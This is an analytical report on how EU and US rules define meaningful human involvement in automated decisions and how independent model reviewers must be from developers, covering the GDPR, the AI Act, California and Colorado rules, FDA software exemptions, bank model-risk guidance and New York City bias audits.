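In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR in a Digital Omnibus separate from the one on AI that became law in July 2026. The proposal would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls the article one of the GDPR's "key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making".

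The member states have since moved closer to EDRi's view. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the compromise text of April 2026, describes an Article 22 that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The point about contracts remains only in a recital, under which a solely automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only possible way to decide.

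A recital would still help the bank argue that instant automated decisions are necessary for its online loans, even though its loan officers could assess the same applications more slowly. But it would give the bank weaker support than the Commission's proposed change to the article itself.

On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported a day later that negotiations between the institutions could start only once the European Parliament had settled its own position (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies as it stands.

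### The AI Act's narrow exceptions

Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it has much less effect under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a person's sign-off doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because human oversight is one of the requirements for systems in that class.

A system listed in Annex III can avoid being classified as high-risk by meeting any one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3). All four are based on the system not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider doesn't have to show separately that the remaining risk is low. The Commission wants authorities to read the exceptions narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights.

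- The system performs a narrow procedural task. It might sort school applications by the grade that each child is applying for. If it ranked documents or labelled them "useful" and "less useful", it would probably have too much effect on the assessment to qualify.
- The system improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. It might flag a contradiction in a finished decision, but it may not put forward a substantially different one.
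- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. It may not replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
- The system performs a preparatory task. It might give a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, but not a recommendation on the particular claim.

Only the exception for detecting patterns depends directly on how good the human review is. Suppose an official refuses a family a housing benefit, and the system then detects that the office granted it to most families in similar circumstances. The system may flag this, but it must also provide information about the discrepancy. A reviewer must then reconsider everything the official took into account, together with the system's finding. According to the Commission, a "proper" review is "meaningful and comprehensive".

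The bar on profiling, which keeps the bank's credit score in the high-risk class, applies to all four exceptions and almost certainly rules them out for the recruitment tool too. It applies even when the people being profiled are the ones doing the reviewing. In one of the Commission's examples, a system checks whether recruiters have departed from their employer's usual hiring patterns, and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics as it does so. The system loses the exception because it profiles the recruiters.

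The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons before it sells the system or puts it into service, and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can ask for the reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Nobody outside the company has to agree beforehand, so a provider that interprets "preparatory" too generously could sell its system for some time before an authority looked at it.

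The Commission's reading is not final. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of GDPR Article 22, but some states regulate automated decisions. California and Colorado treat human involvement in these decisions in almost opposite ways.

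California's privacy regulator has adopted rules under the state's consumer privacy law for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, education, lending and healthcare. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply if the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology "substantially" replaces it when the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

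The regulator's definition of human involvement has three requirements. The human decision-maker must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The recruiter's decision about the applicant with a four-year gap in her CV counts as a human decision only if the recruiter knows whether a score of 62 is a probability or a rank, reads the CV as well as the score, and can put the applicant on the shortlist. Otherwise, the employer is using automated decision-making technology. It must tell applicants before it uses the tool, explain on request how it used the tool, and let them opt out unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

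An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the regulator dropped this in 2025. An employer may therefore fall outside the rules if its recruiter studies every file, even if the recruiter always follows the score. The bank's loans are largely outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts personal information that banks handle under the federal financial privacy law.

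Colorado covers the kind of tool that California left out. Its 2024 AI Act would have regulated "high-risk" systems from 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. Under that wording, the law would still cover an employer whose recruiter made the final choice if an automated score had materially influenced it.

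Human review comes later, as something the consumer receives. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists "meaningful human review" among the new duties, along with notice, individual explanations, a right to correction and three years of record-keeping. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that the definition of an "adverse outcome" includes materially worse terms as well as materially reduced access to an opportunity or service. A tenant who gets the flat but must pay a much higher deposit because of an automated score could therefore have suffered an adverse outcome.

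The planned start date is 1 January 2027. Skadden notes that this depends on the state's attorney general completing the necessary rules by then, and Davis Wright Tremaine says a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

### Software that a clinician can check

Under US medical-device law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a device and may have to review it before it goes on sale. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must work from medical information, such as a patient's records, and not analyse images or signals from medical instruments. It must support or advise a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the developer doesn't intend the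 professional to rely primarily on them.

Suppose a program recommends that a doctor change a patient's antibiotic. The program may be exempt if it shows the recorded allergy, the kidney results and the guideline behind its recommendation, because the doctor can then check the reasoning. The doctor can't do that if the program shows only a drug name and "94% confidence". A program that reads X-rays doesn't qualify for the exemption even if its explanations are perfect.

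Unlike the GDPR test, which depends on what the reviewer actually does, this test depends on what the software makes possible. It is easier to apply because a developer can meet it before the software is used on any patient. But the software stays exempt even if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it, as long as the developer didn't intend that.

The FDA addressed part of this problem in its 2022 guidance by treating software for time-critical decisions as a device, partly because a clinician in an emergency may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that offers only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

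### What the tests ask of the reviewer

The table compares what four of these tests require. Colorado is left out because its law is triggered by the tool's influence, not the reviewer's qualities.

| Test | Knowledge | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the data protection authorities read it | Competence to change the decision | Not specified | All the relevant data | To change the decision |
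| AI Act Article 6(3), exception for detecting patterns, in the Commission's draft | Not specified | Not specified | The system's finding and everything behind the original assessment | To decide whether the discrepancy matters |
| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output | Not specified | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision |
| US exemption for clinical software | That of a health professional | Not in the statute; the FDA's 2022 guidance excluded urgent decisions | The basis for the recommendation | Assumed, since the software only advises |

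The tests are most similar in the information they require. Under each of them, the reviewer must see more than the machine's answer. This is also the easiest requirement for an outsider to verify, because an auditor can look at the reviewer's screen.

California's definition leaves out an obvious factor, which is how long the reviewer spends on each case. A recruiter with 18 seconds per CV may be well trained, have the full file open and be free to change any score, and so come close to meeting the definition on paper. An authority could reply that nobody "analyses" a CV in 18 seconds. It would probably be right, but its argument would depend on how it interprets a general word. A minimum review time would be crude, since some cases are obvious, but a record of how long each review took would be easy to keep and would expose the worst cases.

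The tests also don't require evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes. They describe the conditions for a real decision, but experiments are needed to measure how often people in those conditions simply follow the machine.

### The cost of a strict test

Critics reply that strict tests make quick and mostly harmless automation expensive. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, blames regulators' "maximalist readings" for making GDPR reform necessary. It objects that the Council's approach, with a shorter statute and longer recitals, would give the same regulators more power to interpret the law. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports similar criticism of Colorado's first AI Act for its breadth, its potential burden on businesses and the uncertainty about how to comply.

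Human review can be expensive. Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 applications a month to pay for a purchase in instalments. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the shop would need about 1,670 hours of work a month, or roughly ten full-time employees. Most customers would have to wait for an answer they now get in seconds. Many purchases would be too small to justify the expense, so the shop would stop offering credit on cheap goods and some customers would lose out altogether.

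But Article 22 doesn't require ten minutes for each application. It covers only decisions with significant effects, and refusing to let a customer pay for a toaster in instalments may not have them. Where Article 22 applies, the contract exception can permit automation. The data protection authorities give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need to sift out the irrelevant ones automatically. Under that exception, the shop would have to provide human intervention only to customers who asked for it. If 2% asked, at ten minutes each, that would take about 33 hours a month.

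An appeal protects people less than having a person decide from the start. Some people won't know that they can appeal, and others will assume that the computer was right. The critics reasonably argue that the contract exception is uncertain enough to make a cautious company avoid it. The Council's recital would help, because a company would no longer have to show that automation was the only way to reach a decision.

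Cost is therefore a fairly good reason to let companies automate more decisions openly, with an appeal that works, but a poor reason to relax the definition of human involvement. A bank still pays a loan officer who signs refusals without reading them, and if that signature counted as a human decision, a refused applicant would lose her right under Article 22 to have someone look at her case.

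## The case for reviewers who are separate from developers

If the bank's scoring system underrates everyone who has recently taken maternity leave, someone has to examine the system itself as well as correct individual refusals. Its developers know the code and the data and could start immediately, but they have a stake in approving the system and may overlook the same problem in the review that they overlooked when they built it.

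### Why developers may pass their own work

Suppose four developers at the bank have spent a year on a new scoring system. Their manager has promised it to the lending department by January, and their bonuses depend on meeting that date. In November one of them notices that the system predicts poorly for applicants who moved to the country less than two years ago. A repair would take three months. The team can decide against it without lying, by reasoning that recent arrivals are a small group, that the sample is too small to prove anything, or that the next version will fix the problem. Any of these might be true, but a reviewer who lost nothing by a delay would probably ask for better evidence.

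*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) sets out how supervisors must check the credit models that banks build for themselves. According to its recitals, supervisors should assess the independence of a bank's validators to ensure that there is only "a limited incentive to disguise the model deficiencies and weaknesses". The recitals add that staff who grant loans are typically inclined to give borrowers better ratings in order to sell more.

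Developers with no bonus at stake could still miss problems. The four at the bank trained their system on the repayment records of past customers. Those records include nobody the bank refused, so the system has learned only about the kind of people the bank already approved. After a year with the same data, the team may no longer notice the gap, and if they reviewed the system themselves, they would probably start from the same records. A reviewer from outside the team might ask about the refused applicants in the first meeting.

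Greg Kirczenow, a senior director of AI model risk management at Royal Bank of Canada, makes this second argument in an interview with RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research arm. He describes independent challenge, in which one group of experts examines another's work, as a check against cognitive bias, and he thinks it becomes more valuable as models become more complex. His view is plausible, though his own job is to provide that kind of challenge.

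A reviewer's stake in the outcome and a reviewer's blind spots need different remedies. If a bank moves its reviewers to another department, with their own manager and bonuses, it removes most of the stake. This does little about blind spots if that department hires from the same university courses as the developers and teaches modelling from the same manuals. A labour economist working alongside the developers might spot what they missed, but she would then have to tell her own boss that the planned launch can't go ahead. Most rules concentrate on the stake, probably because it's easier to specify who employs and pays a reviewer than how the reviewer thinks.

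### The 2011 US guidance

The classic argument for separating reviewers from developers is in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies withdrew it in April 2026, but it explains more fully than its successor why separation should help.

Its guiding principle is effective challenge, which it defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". By this definition, even an excellent review is not effective challenge if nobody acts on it.

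According to guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. If a bank asks a statistician to review a new scoring system, for example, the statistician needs a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to get them fixed.

- **Incentives.** She needs a reason to look for faults. Under the guidance, her incentives are stronger the more her work is separate from development, but pay and corporate culture matter too. If the bank rated her on how many models she approved each quarter, giving her a different manager wouldn't help much.
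- **Competence.** She needs the technical skill to criticise the developers' analysis, and she also has to know the lending business. Otherwise she might check every formula and still not realise that the bank plans to use the score for a type of loan that didn't exist when the developers collected their data.
- **Influence.** She needs explicit authority to challenge the developers and to take her findings higher, and her superiors need enough standing to get problems fixed. The agencies suggested looking for a pattern of actual cases in which a bank had changed a model because of validation. A bank can't pass that test with an organisation chart.

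A serious lack of any one of these can make the others useless. A consultant with no ties to the bank has good incentives, but if he doesn't understand credit models he will approve a bad one in good faith.

SR 11-7 said that validators should generally be people who were not responsible for developing or using the model and had no stake in whether it passed. The agencies agreed that users can ask good questions, but warned that they concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their own results and are less likely to object to errors that favour them. A lending manager, for example, may want an accurate score, but if the bank's system approves too many risky loans, the lending department meets its sales target this year and the defaults come later.

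The word "generally" left room for exceptions. The bank's developers could rerun the system on last year's applications in an afternoon, while the statistician might need weeks to understand the data. SR 11-7 accepted that developers and users may be the best people to do some validation work, provided that an independent party critically reviews it and carries out additional checks. The statistician would therefore examine how the developers chose their sample and run tests they hadn't run, for example on recent arrivals. She could use the developers as an important source of information, but she couldn't treat them as objective or rely on them alone.

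The agencies also cautioned in SR 11-7 that "independence is not an end in itself" but a way to align validators' incentives with the purpose of validation. They thought separate reporting lines could support independence, but that banks and supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes, such as which problems the reviewers found and what management did about them.

Where validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. Internal auditors were to assess whether the validators had the right incentives to discover and report problems, and an auditor who had done some of the validation could not help judge the framework as a whole. Banks could also hire outsiders, but had to weigh the benefit against the cost and the time outsiders take to learn a bank's data and systems. Someone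 inside the bank still had to be able to understand their findings.

A small bank that buys one scoring model may not employ anyone who could review it, let alone have a separate department to do it. The guidance allowed simpler arrangements for banks with few or unimportant models. The FDIC did not expect its version of the Federal Reserve text to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets, unless their use of models was significant, complex or especially risky.

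### Validation at EU banks

SR 11-7 was guidance, but EU law requires validators to be separate from developers for one important group of models. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the Capital Requirements Regulation lets a bank, with its supervisor's permission, use its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold in case borrowers default.

The developers' employer has a financial stake in the model's results. Suppose a bank has €1 billion of loans and must hold capital worth 10% of their risk-weighted value. If its model estimates the average risk weight at 40%, the bank needs €40 million (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1). If the model wrongly estimates it at 30%, the bank needs only €30 million and can use the other €10 million elsewhere, so it has little incentive to look for the error.

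The Capital Requirements Regulation describes the validation function only in general terms. The European Commission's delegated regulation gives the detail, listing what supervisors must verify. At every IRB bank, the validators must be separate from the people who design and develop the model and from the staff of the credit risk control function, which is responsible for designing or selecting the bank's rating models and overseeing them. They must also be independent of the managers in charge of lending and of model design, and report directly to senior management.

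Beyond that, a bank can choose between three structures. The less separation it chooses, the more safeguards its supervisor has to check.

- The validators have their own unit, and its head reports to a different senior manager from the head of credit risk control. The supervisor checks that the unit has enough qualified staff and that their pay isn't linked to lending or to credit risk control.
- The validators have their own unit, but both units report to the same senior manager. The supervisor must also check that senior management properly considers the validators' findings, that nobody exerts undue influence on them, that the bank makes corrections on time, and that internal auditors regularly assess all of this.
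- The validators have no separate unit. All the previous safeguards apply, and the supervisor must also verify that there is effective separation between the validators and other staff. Systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the wider financial system, may not choose this structure.

These terms are more precise than those in SR 11-7. A small bank doesn't have to create a department for two people, but it has to show by other means that those two people can say no. The supervisor must also judge whether the structure suits the bank's size and the complexity of its risks.

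A consultancy that develops a bank's model may not also validate it, with one exception. If the consultancy built the model from data pooled across several banks, it may help with validation tasks that require access to the pool, because the bank can't see the other banks' records.

The validators report their findings directly to senior management and to the bank's board or a committee it designates, and supervisors must verify that the findings lead to changes in the models. The bank must validate a new model or a material change before it uses the ratings. Internal auditors review the validators' work at least once a year. In SR 11-7's terms, the delegated regulation covers incentives and influence in some detail, and competence more briefly, by requiring experienced and qualified staff.

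Even so, the European Banking Authority (EBA) reported in its consultation paper *Supervisory handbook on the validation of IRB rating systems* (2022) that national authorities expected different things of the validation function. The EBA wanted to harmonise the function's objective and the subjects on which validators must form an opinion, while letting the methods vary by model.

In practice, the AI Act and the capital rules cover some of the same models, although the Act's recitals say that systems used to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. They overlap because EU banking law has a "use test", under which the ratings that determine capital must also play an essential role in approving loans. If the bank that refused the woman has permission to use IRB for personal loans, separate validators have probably examined the ratings behind her refusal.

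Separate reviewers can find only the kinds of error they are asked to look for. Reviewers of a credit model will mainly have examined whether its ratings predict default. They might therefore pass a model that treats a drop in income during maternity leave as a warning sign, if it predicts well enough.

### New York City's independent auditor

New York City requires more separation than EU banking law does, but for a much narrower review. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The statute calls the audit "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but doesn't define "independent".

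The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined the term by regulation. It published a first draft in September 2022 and a second in December, after comments from employers, law firms, developers of hiring tools and advocacy organisations. The second draft clarified that an auditor may not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer that uses the tool or the vendor that developed or distributed it.

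The final rule requires auditors to be capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. It then excludes anyone with any of three connections:

1. They are or were involved in using, developing or distributing the tool.
2. At any point during the audit, they have an employment relationship with an employer or employment agency that seeks to use the tool, or with its vendor.
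3. At any point during the audit, they have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies.

The time limits sensibly depend on whether a person worked on the tool. An engineer who once worked on the recruitment tool can never audit it, even after leaving the software firm. An accountant at the firm who had nothing to do with the tool could audit it after leaving and selling any shares. The firm's own validation department could not audit the tool because its members are employees, though such a department might satisfy EU banking law if the firm were a bank.

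However, the software firm can still choose the auditor and pay the fee. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that a vendor may have an independent auditor audit its tool. An ordinary fee can hardly count as a forbidden financial interest, because then no auditor could be paid. Since the law requires a new audit every year, an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to please the firm, and the definition doesn't address this.

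The New York rule partly meets SR 11-7's conditions. It removes the strongest conflicting incentives, but it does little to ensure competence, as the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The auditor also has no influence in SR 11-7's sense, because the law doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result. The employer must still comply with anti-discrimination laws, and a published figure may embarrass it or help a rejected applicant's lawyer.

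The compulsory part of the audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest share for any group. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the "impact ratio" for women is about 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

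Auditors have some discretion over which groups to include, and the same example shows why that matters. The lowest ratio in it is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. US employment guidelines traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. However, these women make up less than 1% of the applicants, and the rule lets an auditor exclude any group below 2%. Excluding them may be statistically sound, since one more successful applicant would have raised the ratio to 0.9. But the vendor would much prefer the version without the 0.789, so it helps if the person who decides doesn't work for the vendor.

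The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity. An audit that leaves out disability does not help the applicant whom the recruitment tool marked down for a gap in her CV after she had cancer. An auditor could examine disability voluntarily, but someone would have to pay for the work.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires US federal agencies to use a reviewer who did not develop the system, though the reviewer can come from within the agency. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it as memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025.

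The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, quotes the definition as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system that recommends whether to grant someone a disability benefit would almost certainly qualify.

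Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, capability and costs, and its possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It must include an independent review by someone not involved in developing the AI.

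The timing of the review also matters. A copy of the memorandum, possibly a draft, appears in government records published by the ACLU (2025), a US civil liberties organisation. It directs agencies to establish a process for independent review "before risk acceptance", the point at which the agency decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. A later reviewer would have to criticise a decision that superiors had already made.

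The separation is fairly weak. As Mondaq describes it, the reviewer could work in the same office as the developers and report to the same manager. The test means almost nothing if the agency buys the system, because nobody at the agency helped develop it. An official who chose the product and promised savings from it could apparently review it. SR 11-7 would have discouraged this, because it generally excluded users and anyone with a stake from reviewing. New York's definition expressly excludes people involved in using a tool.

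JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied. Agencies can grant waivers for systems that don't comply, but must track the waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly.

The memorandum appears to still be in force. It replaced guidance from the Biden administration, and FAS, a US science-policy organisation, treated it as the current framework in a 2026 article. FAS describes it as similar to the earlier guidance in some respects but more flexible, leaving more to each agency. An agency could therefore appoint a reviewer who is much more independent of the developers than the memorandum requires.

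### Who assesses a system under the AI Act

The AI Act either requires an outside assessor or does not require a separate one. Under Article 31, these outside assessors, called notified bodies, must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. A competitor's subsidiary might fail a good system or learn from its documentation.

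The body, its top management and its assessors also may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use systems that it needs for its own operations. Article 31 bars them from any activity that could conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy. A certification firm therefore can't advise a provider on its documentation and later assess the same documentation.

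Article 31 also requires the body to be competent, including having enough in-house expertise to judge the work it subcontracts. The body has influence because a provider that needs a certificate can't lawfully market its system without one. It examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can also see the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it and, if other reasonable means have failed, examine the trained model.

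On paper, assessment by a notified body meets all three of SR 11-7's conditions better than any of the other rules. Its weak point is the same as New York's, because the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. But if a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public authority (the market surveillance authority) acts as the notified body, so the provider can't look for a more agreeable one.

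Most providers of Annex III systems, including credit scores and recruitment tools, will use internal control without involving a notified body. A provider's quality management system must set out testing and validation procedures and staff responsibilities, but the Act doesn't bar developers from testing their own work. At the software firm, one engineer could write the recruitment tool, test it and check the documentation. The firm then signs a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it.

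The stricter rule for biometrics covers remote identification, emotion recognition, and the sorting of people by sensitive characteristics inferred from their bodies or faces. Providers that fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications can still assess themselves, apparently because a detailed standard leaves them less room to be lenient with their own work. If the standard for the stadium's face recognition prescribed the test images and the maximum error rate, it would matter less who ran the test. But applying a standard does not address faults that its writers did not foresee.

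By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published, so no provider could yet use this route by applying standards. If the other standards are still missing when the high-risk rules start in December 2027, and the Commission has issued no common specifications, every provider of these biometric systems will need an outside assessor. The delay would then increase independent review in biometrics but not in recruitment or lending.

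For AI in products such as medical devices, product law sets the requirement for an outside assessor. A system that reads X-rays for signs of lung cancer generally needs assessment by a notified body under the EU's medical device rules. The same body can check the AI requirements during that assessment if the authorities have examined it against the main conditions on independence and competence in Article 31. Some product laws let manufacturers do without a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. A manufacturer of an AI product may use that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

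### Why the EU lets most providers assess themselves

In recital 125 of the AI Act, the legislators accepted that the complexity and risks of high-risk systems make outside assessment important. But they limited it "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, and systems outside products pose different kinds of risk. The Commission made a similar argument when it proposed the Act in 2021, saying that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to accumulate. It considered internal checks reasonable when combined with strong enforcement afterwards.

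The argument about expertise was a good one in 2021. An engineer who has certified lifts for twenty years has no particular skill in judging whether a recruitment tool disadvantages people who have been ill. A certificate from that engineer would cost money and cause delay, and it might lead employers to trust the tool too much. In SR 11-7's terms, an assessor who lacks competence can't provide effective challenge, however independent they are.

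That argument gives weaker support for having no separation at all. The Act could have required different staff within the provider to carry out the assessment, as EU banking law does for smaller IRB banks, and this would have needed no outside certifiers. A start-up with two employees would have struggled to comply, but the legislators could have made exceptions for small firms. The legislators' reasons explain why the software firm doesn't need a notified body, but not why the engineer who wrote the tool may be the only person who assesses it.

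Enforcement afterwards partly makes up for this, because the risk of a large fine for a faulty system gives the provider a reason to find the faults. That reason is weaker when other people are unlikely to find them. A rejected applicant, for example, sees only one rejection and can hardly tell that the tool treats a whole group badly. Fines also do little about blind spots, because they can't deter a firm from leaving in a fault it doesn't know about.

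Under the Commission's 2021 draft, the assessment of a credit-scoring system that a bank put on the market or into service would have been part of ordinary banking supervision, so a public authority would have been involved. The final Act dropped this provision, and a bank that builds its own scoring system will now assess it internally, as a software firm would, unless other rules that apply to the bank require more.

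### Five degrees of separation

The table orders reviewers by how separate they are from the developer and lists each rule at the minimum separation it requires. Any organisation may choose more.

| Degree | Who could review the system | Rules that accept this degree |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | The engineer who built it | AI Act internal control: all Annex III areas except biometrics, and biometric systems whose providers have fully applied the standards |
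| Same team | A colleague who did not work on it | M-25-21 for US federal agencies; EU validation rules at IRB banks that are not systemically important, if validators are effectively separate from other staff and report directly to senior management |
| Separate unit | A validation department under the same senior manager as the developers | EU validation rules at systemically important banks, with extra safeguards; SR 11-7 (withdrawn), approximately |
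| Separate reporting line | A validation department under a different senior manager | Not a minimum under any of these rules, but EU banks that choose it face the fewest extra checks |
| Outside body | An auditor or certifier with no ties to the developer | New York City's bias audits; AI Act notified bodies, for other biometric systems and most high-risk AI in Annex I products |

SR 11-7 is the hardest to classify because it prescribed no structure. A colleague on the developers' team could have reviewed the model if they had no stake in the outcome, but most teams have no such person. The smaller EU banks do not fit well under "same team" either, since their validators must be independent of the managers responsible for model design.

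How separate a reviewer must be from the developer doesn't depend on how serious the harm could be or how thorough the review is. A wrong credit score or job rejection can affect someone for years, yet the AI Act requires only the lowest degree of separation for both. If an employer uses the same recruitment tool in New York and Paris, an outsider will check a few ratios for New York, while for Paris, once the high-risk rules apply, the tool's own developer may assess its data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The New York audit protects an applicant better if the ratios reveal the tool's main fault and the developer would rather not see it. The EU assessment is better if the fault is elsewhere and the developer is honest and careful enough to find it.

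## The case for judging the quality of a review instead of reporting lines

Independence doesn't make a review thorough. An auditor in New York can have no ties to the maker of a recruitment tool and still check only a few ratios. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, numbered SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve. They write that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

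### Why rigour could matter more than structure

Suppose a large bank and a small one each review a new loan-scoring system. The large bank has a validation department whose head reports to a different executive than the developers do. None of its three validators has built a machine-learning model. They check that the developers have filled in every page of the standard template, rerun the accuracy figures on the developers' own test data, and approve the system. The small bank has no such department, so it asks a statistician who sits beside the developers, but works on mortgages, to look for flaws in the system. She finds that the data include nobody the bank had refused a loan, tests the score on recent immigrants, and gets the launch postponed.

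The small bank did the better review, even though the large bank looks better on an organisation chart, mostly because of what the statistician knows. The agencies similarly write that technical knowledge and modelling expertise enable "meaningful critique". A separate reporting line doesn't supply that knowledge and may even make it harder to get, because people who are good at building models often want to keep building them.

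Reporting lines are also easier to inspect than reviews. An examiner can establish in ten minutes that validators have their own manager, but may need days to judge whether they did good work. If examiners mostly check structure, banks will spend their money on it. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor of compliance templates, says examiners treated the 2011 guidance as a checklist and cited banks for gaps such as missing paperwork on independent validation. The vendor benefits if banks think they must rewrite their policies, so it may exaggerate. But the OCC (2026) presented the change in similar terms, as part of its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden" and promote examinations based on risk.

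*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in the trade newspaper American Banker, criticizes the agencies but provides some of the best examples for their view. It recalls that Enron had a risk committee, Arthur Andersen had quality controls and WorldCom had internal audit, yet all three firms ended in scandal. Arthur Andersen was Enron's outside auditor, but it also earned large consulting fees from Enron, and a check of reporting lines alone would have missed those fees.

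Reviewers are also scarce. Suppose a bank has 400 models and ten validators, who each work 46 weeks a year, and a thorough validation takes one validator six weeks. They can complete about 77 validations a year (460 ÷ 6), so they would need more than five years to cover all 400 models. If the bank had to show a fresh review of every model each year, validators would have little more than a week for each, compared with more than seven weeks if they could concentrate on the 60 most important.

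SR 26-2 supports that choice through materiality, which combines a model's exposure (how much business depends on its output) with its purpose. A score used to decide on $2 billion of personal loans is clearly material and needs rigorous oversight. A model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on Tuesday probably isn't material, and the bank may only list it and watch whether it becomes more important.

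### The reviewer described in SR 26-2

SR 11-7 tied effective challenge to incentives, competence and influence. The new definition restates competence as "appropriate expertise" and influence as the organisational standing to bring about changes. It drops incentives and instead requires the reviewer to have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity".

"Sufficient" independence is a threshold, whereas the 2011 wording suggested that more separation is always at least somewhat better. Once the reviewer is objective, moving her to another building adds nothing, and the bank might do better to spend the money on her training.

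How much independence a reviewer needs depends on the people and the model. A developer at a bank who shares the team's bonus for launching a scoring system in January would surely not qualify to review it. A statistician from the bank's mortgage team might qualify to review a routine update, since she has her own manager's targets to meet. But if she is reviewing the launch of a system that decides on $2 billion of loans, the bank should worry that she has lunch with the developers every day and may want to join their team next year.

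This test is weak because nobody can observe objectivity directly, and most reviewers sincerely believe they have it. In 2011 the agencies named things a bank could check, including separation, pay practices and corporate culture, but SR 26-2 has no such list. An examiner who doubted the statistician's objectivity would have to infer it from what she tested, what she found and what the bank changed. That is better than reading an organisation chart, but it takes longer and requires an examiner who understands models.

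Read literally, the sentence about organisational structure covers only how a bank arranges its risk staff, because it refers to the structure of the bank's "risk management function". The same document also calls for sufficient independence. A bank would be misreading the guidance if it concluded that structure no longer matters and let the scoring system's developers be its only reviewers.

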